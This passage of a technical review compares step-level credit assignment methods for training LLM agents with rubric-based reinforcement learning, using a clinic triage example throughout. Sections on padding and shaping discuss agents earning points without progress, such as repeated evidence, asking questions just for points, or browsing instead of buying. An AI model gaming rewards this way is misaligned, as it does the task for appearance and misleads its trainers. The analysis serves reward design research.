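| **Average** | | **58.2** | **61.7** |

ResearchRubrics is the most relevant here because experts wrote its criteria. The 3.5-point gain is encouraging, though it was measured on one report for each of 101 questions.

The ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, give less consistent results. With credit only for reading pages, the average was 59.7. Passing credit back to searches raised it to 60.4 but lowered the ResearchRubrics score from 48.6 to 47.2. Adding the previews raised the average to 61.7 and ResearchRubrics to 50.3. Passing credit back to searches helped on three benchmarks but hurt on ResearchRubrics, the expert-written one, so its value for an expert rubric is uncertain.

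The list of earlier evidence has clearer support, since removing it lowered the average over the first three benchmarks by 3.0 points. Removing the step credit lowered that average by 3.5 points, and removing the outcome advantage from the research steps lowered it by 2.3. Step credit alone therefore did better than outcome credit alone, and using both did best. This may partly explain why finer credit failed in CM2, whose turn-level and step-level versions replace the trajectory's advantage with finer credit rather than adding to it.

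*Dr.Credit* also tried adding each step's later credits to its own, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, but the average fell from 61.7 to 59.9. The explicit link from page to search worked better here than a share of all later credits, although in principle a step should get credit for what it makes possible. The outcome advantage still carries some information about long-term effects.

The extra grading added about 29 judge tasks per trajectory. Even so, training took 15% less time than with GRPO, because the agent learned to finish in fewer steps and the judge could work while other trajectories were still running.

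### Fixed rules when almost every episode fails

Early in training, an agent may produce no good trajectories to learn from. *TRCA* sampled rollouts from a small language model on household tasks in ALFWorld and shopping tasks in WebShop. The agent failed in 96.5% of the rollouts, and 85.6% of the rollout groups contained no successes, so those groups gave GRPO no learning signal.

Human annotators and GPT-4o then looked at the individual actions in the failed episodes and found a useful signal in 72.2% of those actions. This figure includes every action that the software could parse and execute, even if the action revealed nothing and completed no part of the task, so the share that made real progress may be much smaller.

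*TRCA* grades steps with fixed rules instead of a judge. Before training, a language model writes fifteen yes-or-no rules for each benchmark. Five detect useful evidence, such as the location of an object the agent needs. Five detect when part of the task is complete, and five detect invalid actions, such as a command the environment rejects. A program fills in the details of each task and checks the rules after every step.

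If the budgets for evidence, execution and invalid actions are e, x and v, the basic reward for a step is

F = (e/5) × evidence rules met + (x/5) × execution rules met − (v/5) × invalidity rules triggered

The bonus B uses the same formula without the penalty and counts only rules that no earlier step has met. The step's rubric reward is 0.2F + 0.8B.

*TRCA* adds the environment's reward for completing the task to this, then computes a reward-to-go with a discount of 0.95 per step. It compares each step's reward-to-go with that of other steps taken in similar situations, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. Only the text of the action gets this credit, not the reasoning before it.

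With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised success from 83.3% to 94.5% on ALFWorld and from 75.0% to 83.8% on WebShop, averaged over three training runs. GraphGPO, which assigns step credit by linking states to successful endings, reached 93.3% on ALFWorld and 80.3% on WebShop. GraphGPO therefore achieved most of the ALFWorld gain over GRPO without a rubric.

With a smaller model, using only the bonus lowered ALFWorld success from 92.0% to 88.3%. This doesn't show that repeated rewards help, because removing F also removes the penalties for invalid actions.

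A clinic could use such rules to catch a repeated question or a test order with missing details. It would still need a judge to decide whether the agent explained the danger signs clearly.

### When progress rewards leave the best policy unchanged

The clinic's instalments add up to the score the clinic cares about. *TRCA*'s rewards come on top of the reward for success, so they might make a less successful policy look better. A theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999 gives a form of progress reward that avoids this. It assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any measure of progress. For moving from s to s′, the agent receives

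γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount per step. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem, adding this reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. No other form of reward for moving between situations guarantees this for every task, apart from rescaling the original reward. In episodes that end, it is enough to set the potential to zero at the end.

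The reason is easiest to see without a discount. Over an episode, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the potential terms sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start). The starting potential is the same for every policy and the final one is zero, so every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount.

Suppose the clinic counts having test results as progress, and sets Φ to 0.2 after U and to zero otherwise. Ordering the tests then adds 0.2 to the reward, and the final step subtracts it. At p = 0.3, U still averages 0.48 and R 0.53. The good and bad follow-ups after U now have action values of 0.7 and 0.1 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, but they still differ by 0.6.

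If the clinic lets the agent keep the 0.2, U averages 0.68 and training favours it. U would then beat R for any agent that follows up well even occasionally. The final payment matters because, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out, the agent's own actions affect which situation it ends in. Paying for the progress that remains at the end is the same as adding a new objective.

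*TRCA*'s bonus is the increase in a potential, the total weight of the evidence and execution rules met so far. This potential depends on the agent's history, but *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the potential-based shaping theorem to such potentials. The bonus still departs from the theorem in two ways. It is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the factor γ on Φ(s′), although the return uses a discount of 0.95. The potential also doesn't return to zero at the end, so the undiscounted bonuses add up to the final coverage. *TRCA* doesn't claim that the best policy stays the same.

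Suppose, as an invented example, that success earns 1 and meeting all the rules earns a total bonus of 0.8, ignoring the discount and the basic reward. A thorough route meets all the rules and succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 on average. A direct route meets 40% of them and succeeds 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9 + 0.32 = 1.22. The agent learns the thorough route, even though it fails five times as often.

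Setting the final potential to zero would fix this, but it would also remove the differences in return between failed episodes, which *TRCA* needs most. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that, with this correction, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return in tasks with a single goal reward. The agent would again have nothing to learn from a group of failures. A compromise is to give the bonus early in training and gradually reduce it to zero, so that only the original objective determines the final policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an existing method that does this.

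### Earning points without making progress

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes. *TRCA*'s basic reward has this weakness because it can reward the same observation several times. Satisfying an evidence rule for the first time earns one unit, 0.2 from the basic reward and 0.8 from the bonus. Satisfying it again earns 0.2, so five repetitions earn as much as one discovery, before discounting. The rules against repeated, ineffective actions limit this, but only if the repetition triggers them. It would be safer to reward evidence once and keep the penalties at every step.

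The agent can still do things just for the points when each criterion is rewarded only once. Suppose the clinic's rubric gives one point for each of ten questions the agent asks about the patient's history. The agent can earn more by asking all ten and ignoring the answers than by arranging a same-day examination, which is worth three points. A better criterion requires the agent to use the answer, for example by checking a prescription against the patient's allergies. The clinic can also deduct a little from the score for each question, so that asking is worthwhile only when the answer is likely to help.

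*Dr.Credit* could also have encouraged padding, because it credits evidence at each step and gives 5% of its outcome reward for making tool calls, up to a limit. But the average number of steps fell from 13.2 early in training to 7.8 near the end, so the agent didn't learn to prolong its searches to earn more reward. The list of earlier evidence probably helped. When the judge rescored GRPO's trajectories with the list, 20.9% of the top grades it had given without the list fell to zero. In these cases, earlier pages had already supplied evidence for the criterion.

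The opposite error is to give no credit for information that rules something out. In ALFWorld, opening an empty drawer narrows the search, but a rule based on whether the agent finds the missing object gives that step no credit. In *Dr.Credit*, a page that disproves a plausible explanation gets no credit unless it advances one of the criteria.

Standardisation can turn zero credit into a penalty. If the credits in a group have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the zero credit for reading the page that ruled out the explanation becomes a step credit of −1. This cancels an outcome advantage of +1, so training doesn't encourage the agent to read such pages even when they lead to a good report.

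The wording of a criterion can ensure that useful tests get credit even when they come back negative. "Establishes whether the patient has appendicitis" gives the same credit for a clear scan as for one that shows an inflamed appendix, whereas "finds the inflamed appendix" rewards only the second result. The judge can also grade the decision to scan before seeing the result, by asking whether the result could change what the agent should do next. Rewards for medical tests must still account for their cost and risk.

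### The expert's follow-up and the agent's

An expert who grades the clinic's first step will probably prefer the urgent work-up, because a competent doctor would read the results and call a surgeon. If the follow-up were always good and the agent chose the two routes equally often, the advantages would be +0.15 for U and −0.15 for R. At p = 0.3, they are −0.025 for U and +0.025 for R.

An expert grading a step assumes that the agent will continue competently, but it may not. Research agents have the same problem. *Dr.Credit* gives 0.5 for an excellent page without checking whether the agent later uses it, which assumes that a competent writer will. The outcome advantage partly corrects for this.

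The expert's estimates could guide training as potentials. The potential Φ is the score the expert expects, which is 0.75 at the start, 0.9 after U and 0.6 after R, and Φ is zero at the end. Without a discount, the steps earn the following rewards, including the episode score at the end.

| Episode | First step | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, well | +0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| U, badly | +0.15 | −0.6 | −0.45 |
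| R, well | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| R, badly | −0.15 | −0.1 | −0.25 |

If training credits each step with only its own reward, the agent learns to choose U and to follow up well, which is the best policy if it can learn both. If training uses the reward-to-go, the first step averages −0.27 for U and −0.22 for R, so the agent learns to choose R until its follow-up improves. The same expert estimates can favor either U or R, depending on how many later rewards count towards the first step. Learned step scorers can adjust this more gradually.

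Crediting U before the follow-up is good enough does lasting harm only if the follow-up can't improve. The same is true of DRACO's bias towards the urgent work-up.

The clinic can show the expert several of the agent's actual follow-ups before asking for a grade. The expert can then give two marks for the first step, one assuming a competent colleague takes over and one assuming this agent continues. If the marks are far apart, the follow-up should probably be trained first. The second mark will go out of date as the agent improves, so the expert has to update it from time to time.

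Alternatively, the clinic can have a nurse read every urgent result and complete the handover, which makes the expert's assumption true. The urgent work-up is then worth about 0.9 regardless of what the agent would have done next, so the expert's grade for the first step is also the right grade for training.

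## Training a critic on rubric scores

A critic can learn from scored episodes how the agent tends to follow up, and new episodes can keep its estimates up to date.

Researchers use "critic" for two kinds of model. A *value critic* reads a trajectory up to some point and predicts the whole episode's score. A step's credit is the change in that prediction after the critic reads the step, so the credit goes wrong when the critic predicts badly. A *decomposition critic* reads a finished trajectory with a known score and divides that score among the steps. Its shares can add up to the exact score for every trajectory even if they credit the wrong steps.

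### Predicting the score from a partial trajectory

If V̂(sₜ) is the prediction before step t, the credit of that step is

cₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

with the actual episode score in place of the prediction after the last step. For the clinic agent that follows up well three times in ten, an exact critic predicts 0.505 at the start, 0.48 after an urgent work-up (U) and 0.53 after a routine booking (R). The changes in prediction are therefore the true advantages in all four episodes. U gets −0.025 every time the agent chooses it, however the follow-up turns out, so there is no luck to average out. (If the scan itself could come back either way, the change in prediction would include that luck and would equal the advantage only on average.)

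A trained critic makes errors, and the true difference between the routes is only 0.05. In the table, the starting prediction stays at 0.505, while the predictions made after the first step vary.

| Error in the critic | Prediction after U | Prediction after R | Credit for U | Credit for R | Route favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.53 | −0.025 | +0.025 | R |
| 0.05 too high after both | 0.53 | 0.58 | +0.025 | +0.075 | R |
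| 0.05 too high after U | 0.53 | 0.53 | +0.025 | +0.025 | neither |
| 0.05 too high after U, 0.05 too low after R | 0.53 | 0.48 | +0.025 | −0.025 | U |

An error that affects both routes equally does no harm, because it raises the credit for both actions by the same amount. An error of 0.05 that occurs only after U gives U's credit the wrong sign and removes the preference for R. Running more episodes doesn't help unless the critic learns from them, because otherwise the same error recurs in every episode.

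The credit for the follow-up is much less sensitive to errors in the critic's prediction. If the prediction after U is 0.05 too high, a good follow-up gets +0.37 instead of +0.42 and a bad one gets −0.23 instead of −0.18, so the difference between them is still 0.6.

Schulman and colleagues' generalized advantage estimation is a compromise between the critic's prediction and the actual score. It credits a step with its own change in prediction plus the later changes, each multiplied by λ for every step of distance (and by a discount, which the clinic doesn't use). At λ = 0, a step gets only its own change. At λ = 1, the changes add up to the episode score minus the starting prediction, which is the shared score again. If the critic is 0.05 too high after U, the average credit is 0.025 − 0.05λ for U and 0.025 for R. Setting λ to 0.5 therefore restores half of the true difference but also brings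 back half the noise from the follow-up.

AgentPRM, a step scorer by Xi and colleagues, estimates the values of an agent's steps this way. In the comparison below, it stays fixed while the agent trains.

### Dividing the score of a finished episode

The idea of dividing a known score comes from *RUDDER* (2018). It trains a recurrent network to predict the total reward of an episode, then splits the prediction into contributions from each step. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. If a step's contribution is the change in the prediction when the network reads that step, the network is also a value critic. In one artificial task, RUDDER's average learning time rose by about a tenth as the delay before the reward grew from 10 to 35. With Monte Carlo estimation, which learns from total rewards, it rose nearly fivefold.

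Some later methods do without the running prediction. As *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) recounts, one of them fits a reward r̂ for each step by minimising

( Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ) − R )²

averaged over episodes, where R is the episode's total reward. Another gives every step an equal share.

The sum doesn't determine the shares. For example, here are two ways to divide the clinic's scores. The second moves 0.2 from the follow-up to the first step whenever the first step is U.

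| Episode | Score | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, well | 0.9 | 0.48 + 0.42 | 0.68 + 0.22 |
| U, badly | 0.3 | 0.48 − 0.18 | 0.68 − 0.38 |
| R, well | 0.6 | 0.53 + 0.07 | 0.53 + 0.07 |
| R, badly | 0.5 | 0.53 − 0.03 | 0.53 − 0.03 |

Both divisions fit all four scores exactly, so scoring more episodes could not show which is right. But if training credits each step with its own share, the first division favours R by 0.05 and the second favours U by 0.15. The division a network learns depends on its design and starting parameters, which have nothing to do with medicine.

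Reward-to-go gives the first step the sum of all the shares. If the shares sum exactly to the outcome, that step gets the whole episode score however it is divided (0.48 + 0.42 and 0.68 + 0.22 are both 0.9), so the division doesn't help with triage.

### Writing criteria for each step

*ARCO* combines this kind of decomposition with a rubric. Its agent answers questions that require several facts, such as what year a certain professor's university was founded. On HotpotQA, a set of such questions, the agent can search up to three times before it answers. A separate rubric model reads the question, the steps so far and the latest action. It writes three criteria for that action and rates the action on each one from −1 to 1. The average of the three ratings is the step score sₜ.

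The agent and the rubric model both start by imitating examples. GPT-5.4 writes the criteria and ratings. The weaker GPT-4o-mini was chosen to produce the trajectories because a near-perfect agent would supply hardly any bad actions for the rubric model to learn from. The agent then trains on the outcome alone for a few passes through the data while the rubric model adjusts to fresh trajectories. After that, the agent learns only from the step scores, and the outcome affects it only through the rubric model.

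The rubric model and the agent update on the same batch. The rubric model minimises (Σ sₜ − R)², plus a penalty for drifting from its original wording. Without the penalty, it could fit the outcomes by writing meaningless criteria whose scores happen to add up to R. The agent's credit for a step is the reward-to-go minus the average reward-to-go of steps in the same position, so training compares a first search, for example, with other first searches.

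If the sums were exact, this would give the first search the same noisy credit as an outcome reward. They aren't exact, because the rubric model isn't given the correct answer and has to estimate from the trajectory how well the agent did. Its total may therefore be less affected by luck, but it may also include the model's own errors.

The table gives the percentage of HotpotQA answers that exactly matched the reference, all with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B.

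| Training signal | Exact match |
|---|---|
| *ARCO* | 42.8 |
| Outcome only (R1-Searcher) | 41.0 |
| *ARCO* without rubric text | 39.8 |
| AgentPRM | 38.6 |
| Trajectory-level rubric, written in advance | 38.0 |
| *ARCO* with three fixed criteria for every step | 38.0 |
| Imitation only | 35.4 |

*ARCO*'s lead over outcome-only training is nine of the 500 evaluation questions, and its lead over the version without rubric text is fifteen. The reported figures also come from whichever checkpoint did best on those same questions, which inflates every method's score. The more persuasive result is that *ARCO* had the highest exact match in all six combinations of three datasets and two models. The rubric model can be small, since one with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 4 billion.

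Outcomes in training were scored by exact match with a reference answer, not by an expert rubric. This probably put the trajectory-level rubric at a disadvantage, since the agent trained on it was tested on a different measure. The results suggest that written criteria help a model learn step scores from right-or-wrong outcomes, but they don't show that the model could correctly divide an expert's score among the steps.

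The results in *ARCO* give some reason to doubt that it could. The paper reports how often a step from a correct trajectory scores higher than a step from an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. The rate was 82–87% for final answers but only 58–65% for searches, so the scores were least informative about the early decisions. The paper attributes this to the sum constraint, which is plausible. But correct credit for an early step can also be a poor predictor of the outcome. For example, an exact critic scores the routine booking higher than the urgent work-up at p = 0.3, even though the best episode in the clinic starts with an urgent work-up.

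With an expert rubric, the clinic could replace the single sum with a separate sum for each criterion. For example, the step scores for "asks about medicines and allergies" would add up to the verdict on that criterion. This stops credit from moving between criteria, but it doesn't determine which step earned each verdict. The steps the judge cites could supply that information.

### Learning from ranked trajectories

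An expert may find it easier to say which of two consultations was better than to score either one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, learn step credit from such rankings with a method called iStar. They sort the trajectories for a task into better and worse ones, then train a second language model to make the better ones more probable relative to the worse. The reward for taking action a in situation s is

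r = β log( π₂(a | s) / π(a | s) )

where π₂ is the second model, π is the agent before its update, and β is 0.05 in their experiments. An action gets a positive reward if the second model considers it more probable than the agent does. They standardise these rewards over all steps in the rollout group and add them to the ordinary trajectory advantage.

This removes the ambiguity left by the sum constraint. The second model's probabilities must add up to 1 at every step, so it can't raise the rewards of all the actions at one step and lower those of all the actions at the next.

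But the result depends on which episodes count as good. If the clinic counts scores above 0.7 as good, every good episode starts with U, and the second model learns to make U more probable. With a threshold of 0.4, every bad episode starts with U, so the model learns to make U less probable. With a threshold of 0.55, U starts half of the good episodes and half of the bad ones, so the first choice gets no step credit. The step reward reflects how often a choice leads to an episode above the threshold, but the true advantage depends on the average score.

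On WebShop, iStar raised success from 77.4% to 86.5%, averaged over three runs. The test closest to a rubric was SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations. GPT-4o rates how well the agent reached its goal from 0 to 10, and trajectories above 6 count as good. In the hard scenarios, an 8-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when talking to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when talking to GPT-4o. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points are relative increases of about 2% and 7%, although Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%. The smaller gain is not much larger than the variation between runs.

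The results also depended on how the outcome and step rewards were combined. In single runs on WebShop, outcome rewards alone reached 76.6%. Adding the step rewards to the outcome rewards before standardising reached 81.3%, and standardising the two separately reached 89.1%.

An earlier version of the paper, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), called the method OPRL and claimed that its rewards are potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. The later version claims only that the objective fits a standard model of pairwise preferences, with a separate reward for each step. The weaker claim is safer because shaping terms should cancel over an episode, whereas the step rewards in the proof add up to the trajectory's quality.

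### Telling the critic more than the agent knows

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also trains on pairs of trajectories, but gives its critic information that the agent lacks. The agent writes a program or a web page with a simulated human partner. It starts from a vague description and has up to ten rounds to find out what the partner wants. The critic is given the reference solution, so it can identify a question that uncovers a missing requirement as soon as the agent asks it. In the *ResidencyRL* case of the woman with swollen lips, a critic given the diagnosis could directly credit the question about her blood-pressure drug.

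A critic built on a language model usually gets a new output layer that produces a number. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a layer generalises poorly when training data are limited. Their critic instead scores an action by the average log-probability of its tokens, which is closer to what language models originally learn to do. They report success and win rates 6 percentage points above those of other multi-turn training methods.

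Showing the critic the diagnosis need not cause outcome bias. Suppose a same-day scan is worth +0.4 to the one patient in five who has appendicitis and −0.05 to each of the other four. A critic that knows the diagnosis gives the scan one of these two scores, and they average 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.05 = +0.04 across patients, which is the right credit for an agent that can't tell the patients apart. A pass-or-fail judge with the same knowledge assigns the wrong credit because its verdicts leave out the sizes of the gains and losses.

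The critic therefore has to preserve those sizes, and training has to include the two kinds of patient in realistic proportions. Dividing by the spread within each patient's rollout group would hide the sizes again.

### Scoring steps without a trained value critic

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a classifier to do the attribution that DRACO gets from a large judge. Given a criterion and a response, the classifier estimates how relevant each token is to the verdict. If a response breaks the rule "do not provide mathematical formulas", for example, the penalty should fall on the formula. To make training examples, a language model either edits a good response as little as possible so that it breaks one rule, or writes a response without seeing the rule. A language model then marks the relevant passages.

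During reinforcement learning, *Rubrics to Tokens* converts the verdict on each criterion to +1 or −1 and multiplies it by each token's relevance to that criterion. It standardises these token scores within the response, averages them over the criteria and adds them to the GRPO advantage at half weight. The paper reports better instruction following than its baselines, but it tested single responses, not agents.

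The standardisation would have odd effects on a long trajectory. Suppose an agent takes twenty steps of equal length and fails a criterion to which only one step is relevant. That step gets −4.4 and each of the others gets +0.23, so the failure encourages nineteen unrelated steps. The problem is worse when the failure is an omission, because no step is clearly relevant. The relevance estimates are then all close to zero, and standardising magnifies the small differences between them.

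In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train only the agent. Their method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial model that outputs probabilities for yes-or-no questions. They give the model the log of the episode, including whether the agent succeeded, and ask whether each step made progress towards completing the task. They standardise the probabilities within the rollout group, dividing by at least 0.1 so that small differences stay small, and add the results to the agent's usual advantage.

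With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, this raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. Scoring cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run and took under 2% of the training time. The kind of action explained 39% of the variance in the scores and the episode's outcome only 7%, so the scores didn't just reflect the known outcome.

Fan and colleagues also found a failure that matters for triage, in which a WebShop agent learned to keep browsing instead of buying. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. Comparing every step with the average of all steps therefore discouraged purchases. In a pilot run, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three updates. They fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches,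 so the agent learned when to search and when to buy from the outcome reward alone.

Triage is a choice between kinds of action, so if the clinic compared urgent work-ups only with each other, the step credit would carry no information about whether to order one. If it compared all steps together, an urgent work-up could get low credit because an untrained agent follows it up badly, or high credit because the scoring model scores tests as progress. The method therefore suits the follow-up better than the triage decision. Fan and colleagues tested it on only two benchmarks, with one small agent, a closed scoring model and no expert rubric.

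### How many scored episodes a critic needs

None of these papers trained a critic on an expert's scores, so the number of episodes a clinic would need is uncertain. As a rough guide, in the example with p = 0.3, the average score of 30 episodes after U has a standard error of 0.05, so an ordinary error could erase the difference between the routes. Halving the standard error takes about 120 episodes after U alone.

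For a single opening message, training with a critic takes about as many episodes as training with a shared score. A critic reduces that number only by applying what it learned from other patients or earlier batches. For example, a critic trained on chest pain and headache cases where neglected test results lowered the score may predict the same effect for abdominal pain, but it may not account for how abdominal pain differs.

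The published training sets are far too large for most experts to score. Zhou and colleagues generated 15,000 trajectories for programming and 6,000 for web design. At ten minutes each, a physician would need 2,500 hours to score the first set and 1,000 hours to score the second. *ARCO* used 2,000 training questions per dataset. In the warm-up, it sampled several trajectories for each question, and a program checked the answers.

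A clinic would therefore need an automatic judge to score most episodes, and the critic would learn that judge's mistakes. The physician's time is better spent scoring a few hundred episodes kept out of training. These can test both the judge's verdicts and the critic's predictions, as long as enough of them follow each route. If the critic predicted each verdict separately, these episodes would also show which criterion it gets wrong, although this wouldn't reduce the number of episodes needed.

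### When the agent changes

A value critic predicts average scores for the agent that produced its training data. Suppose the clinic agent's rate of good follow-up then rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The average score is now 0.66 after U and 0.56 after R, so U is better. A critic trained on the old episodes still predicts 0.48 after U and 0.53 after R, so it keeps steering the agent towards R.

The error can also sustain itself, because as the agent chooses U less often, the critic has fewer episodes from which to learn that U has improved. If the probability of U falls to 5%, a batch of 128 episodes (the size Fan and colleagues use) contains about six that include U. The clinic could prevent this by having the agent start a fixed share of training episodes with an urgent work-up.

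*ARCO* and iStar address the problem by updating the scorer on the agent's latest trajectories. *ARCO* beat AgentPRM, which stayed fixed, by 1.6 to 10.0 points across its six settings. That fits the argument for updating, but the two methods differ in several other ways, and no ablation in *ARCO* freezes only the rubric model.

DM-PRM doesn't go stale in the same way, because its scores depend more on the step than on the agent. Its average score for going to a new place was 0.48 in the first ALFWorld update and 0.45 in the seventeenth, though the agent had changed a lot in between. The drawback is that such a scorer never learns whether the agent it scores reads its test results.

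Frequent updates are practical only with an automatic judge, since a physician would need 21 hours to score one batch of 128 episodes. The clinic can check for staleness with less work by comparing the critic's predictions after each route with the average scores of recent episodes on that route. If the predicted gap between the routes differs from the actual gap by 0.05 or more, the critic is no longer reliable for the first choice. Raising λ towards 1 then gives the actual scores more weight until its predictions are accurate again.

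## Comparing actions from the same point and testing the credit

A clinic can measure what follows an action instead of training a critic to predict it. It holds the situation fixed, varies the action, lets the agent continue as usual, and compares the average episode scores. The difference between two actions' averages is the difference in their credit. For the agent that follows up well three times in ten, many episodes from the same opening message would average about 0.48 after an urgent work-up (U) and 0.53 after a routine booking (R).

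Getting several actions from the same situation is difficult. Some situations recur by chance in the rollouts that training already collects. For the others, the clinic has to save the situation and run the agent from it again.

### Situations that recur by chance

An agent in a simulated house often returns to the same room, and one in a simulated shop returns to the same page of search results. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats in a method called GiGPO. It looks for identical situations within a rollout group and computes the discounted reward-to-go from each visit. The step's advantage is

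(reward-to-go − mean over all visits to that situation) / spread

where the spread is the standard deviation or simply 1. GiGPO adds this to the trajectory's ordinary advantage.

In one shopping example, an agent clicks the wrong item, goes back to the results page, clicks the right item and succeeds. Another agent goes to the next page of results and fails. GiGPO can compare the two clicks and the move to the next page because all three start from the same results page. It ranks clicking the right item first, clicking the wrong item second (because success came later) and going to the next page last.

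With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised success from 77.6% to 90.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. The ALFWorld result comes from the version that divides by the standard deviation, and the WebShop result from the version that doesn't. The extra arithmetic took about half a second of a six-minute training update. More than 65% of the situations in ALFWorld recurred, so GiGPO had many chances to compare actions taken from the same situation.

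Situations repeat far less often in a consultation, because patients and agents word things differently each time. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a step gets no step-level signal if its situation occurs only once, or if every visit leads to the same return. If no situation recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. The clinic could get more repeats by matching situations on the current screen alone, but the right action on the same appointment screen depends on whether the agent has already read a worrying scan.

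### Why the first step is different

Some methods, such as SRaR, compare steps with the same number across rollouts instead of searching for repeats. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back to the Definition* that this works only for the first step, which every rollout takes from the same point. After that, the trajectories have usually diverged, so their average isn't the value of any one situation.

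Suppose the clinic agent follows up well 90% of the time and chooses the two routes equally often. Its episodes average 0.84 after U and 0.59 after R, so the average for all second steps is 0.715. A good follow-up after R scores 0.6. This is 0.115 below that average, so the follow-up gets negative credit even though it is the better of the two actions available.

Yao and colleagues call this a systematic bias. It biases the estimate of the situation's value but needn't bias training. The same 0.715 is subtracted from the score of every follow-up to R, good or bad, which only adds noise as long as each step gets its full reward-to-go and training doesn't divide by the spread.

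GiGPO adds no new information at the first step, where the comparison is valid. The clinic's earlier group of four scored 0.9 and 0.3 after U, and 0.5 twice after R. Without discounting or division by the spread, both parts of GiGPO's advantage at the first step equal the episode score minus the group mean of 0.55, so adding them only doubles that value.

GiGPO does help with the follow-up. If it identifies the two situations after U as the same, it compares 0.9 and 0.3 with their own mean of 0.6. The good follow-up gets a step advantage of +0.3 and the bad one gets −0.3, regardless of how routine bookings turned out.

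### Joining trajectories into a graph

Yao and colleagues go further and join all the rollouts for a task into a graph, in which each distinct situation is a node and each action is an arrow to the next situation. Their method, GRAFT, sets the value of each final node to the outcome of its episode. It then works backwards, giving every other node the average discounted value of the nodes its actions led to, weighted by how often each transition occurred. The basic credit for a step is the change in value along its arrow, as with a value critic.

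For the clinic's group of four, without discounting, the values are 0.6 after U, 0.5 after R and 0.55 at the start. Each of the two urgent work-ups gets +0.05 for its first step, however its own follow-up went, whereas a shared score gives them +0.35 and −0.25. The total credit for U is +0.10 either way. Both methods compare the same two averages from the same four episodes, so the steadier credit doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed to tell the routes apart.

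The graph has an advantage when different trajectories reach the same point. Suppose one agent orders a scan at once, and another books a routine appointment but orders the same scan when the pain gets worse. Both scans show an inflamed appendix. GRAFT can pool what happened after the two scans to better estimate the value of that result to either agent.

GRAFT finds such meeting points in free text by merging situations whose embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) are similar enough. This could be risky in medicine, because "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" can have similar embeddings. A clinic could require exact matches on a short list of facts, such as test results, allergies and who is responsible for the case.

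With the 7-billion-parameter model, GRAFT succeeded in 98.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.8% of WebShop tasks. GraphGPO, the earlier graph method, succeeded in 95.3% and 80.3%, though Yao and colleagues took those figures from its original paper.

The GRAFT paper argues that the method works because its credit follows the definition of an advantage, but the paper's ablation gives some reason for doubt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a simpler version of GRAFT reached 96.1% on ALFWorld when it normalised the credits within each node. Without that normalisation, which isn't part of the definition, it reached only 71.3%, slightly below the 72.8% reported for GRPO. The unnormalised changes in value may have been too small for the learning rate. On WebShop, the unnormalised version still beat GRPO, 72.9% to 56.8%.

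### Trusting a step's estimate less when luck dominates

The same action in the same situation can receive very different credit depending on what the agent does afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that both select the three-meat flavour a customer asked for. One finishes the purchase in 8 steps, while the other browses further and finishes in 23, so discounting leaves it with a smaller return. GiGPO gives the same correct click +3.33 in the first episode and −1.51 in the second.

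AdaStep multiplies GiGPO's step advantage by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding it to the trajectory's advantage. For each situation, the weight is

w = variance between actions / (variance between actions + average variance within an action)

The variance between actions measures how much their average returns differ, and the variance within an action measures how much the return varies when the agent repeats that action. Wang and colleagues prove that this weight minimises the expected squared error of the step estimate, assuming visits to a situation are independent. In the example, the two clicks now get +1.07 and +0.35.

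For the clinic's first choice at p = 0.3, the variance between actions is 0.0006 and the average variance within an action is 0.0389, which gives a weight of 0.016. At p = 0.9, the weight rises to 0.48 because the routes differ more and the follow-up varies less. The weight for the follow-up is 1 because nothing random happens afterwards.

These weights are reasonable, but they don't solve the triage problem. AdaStep falls back on the trajectory's advantage, which at the first step is the same noisy score, so the weight changes the size of the first choice's credit but not its sign. The weight does stop GiGPO from counting that noise twice.

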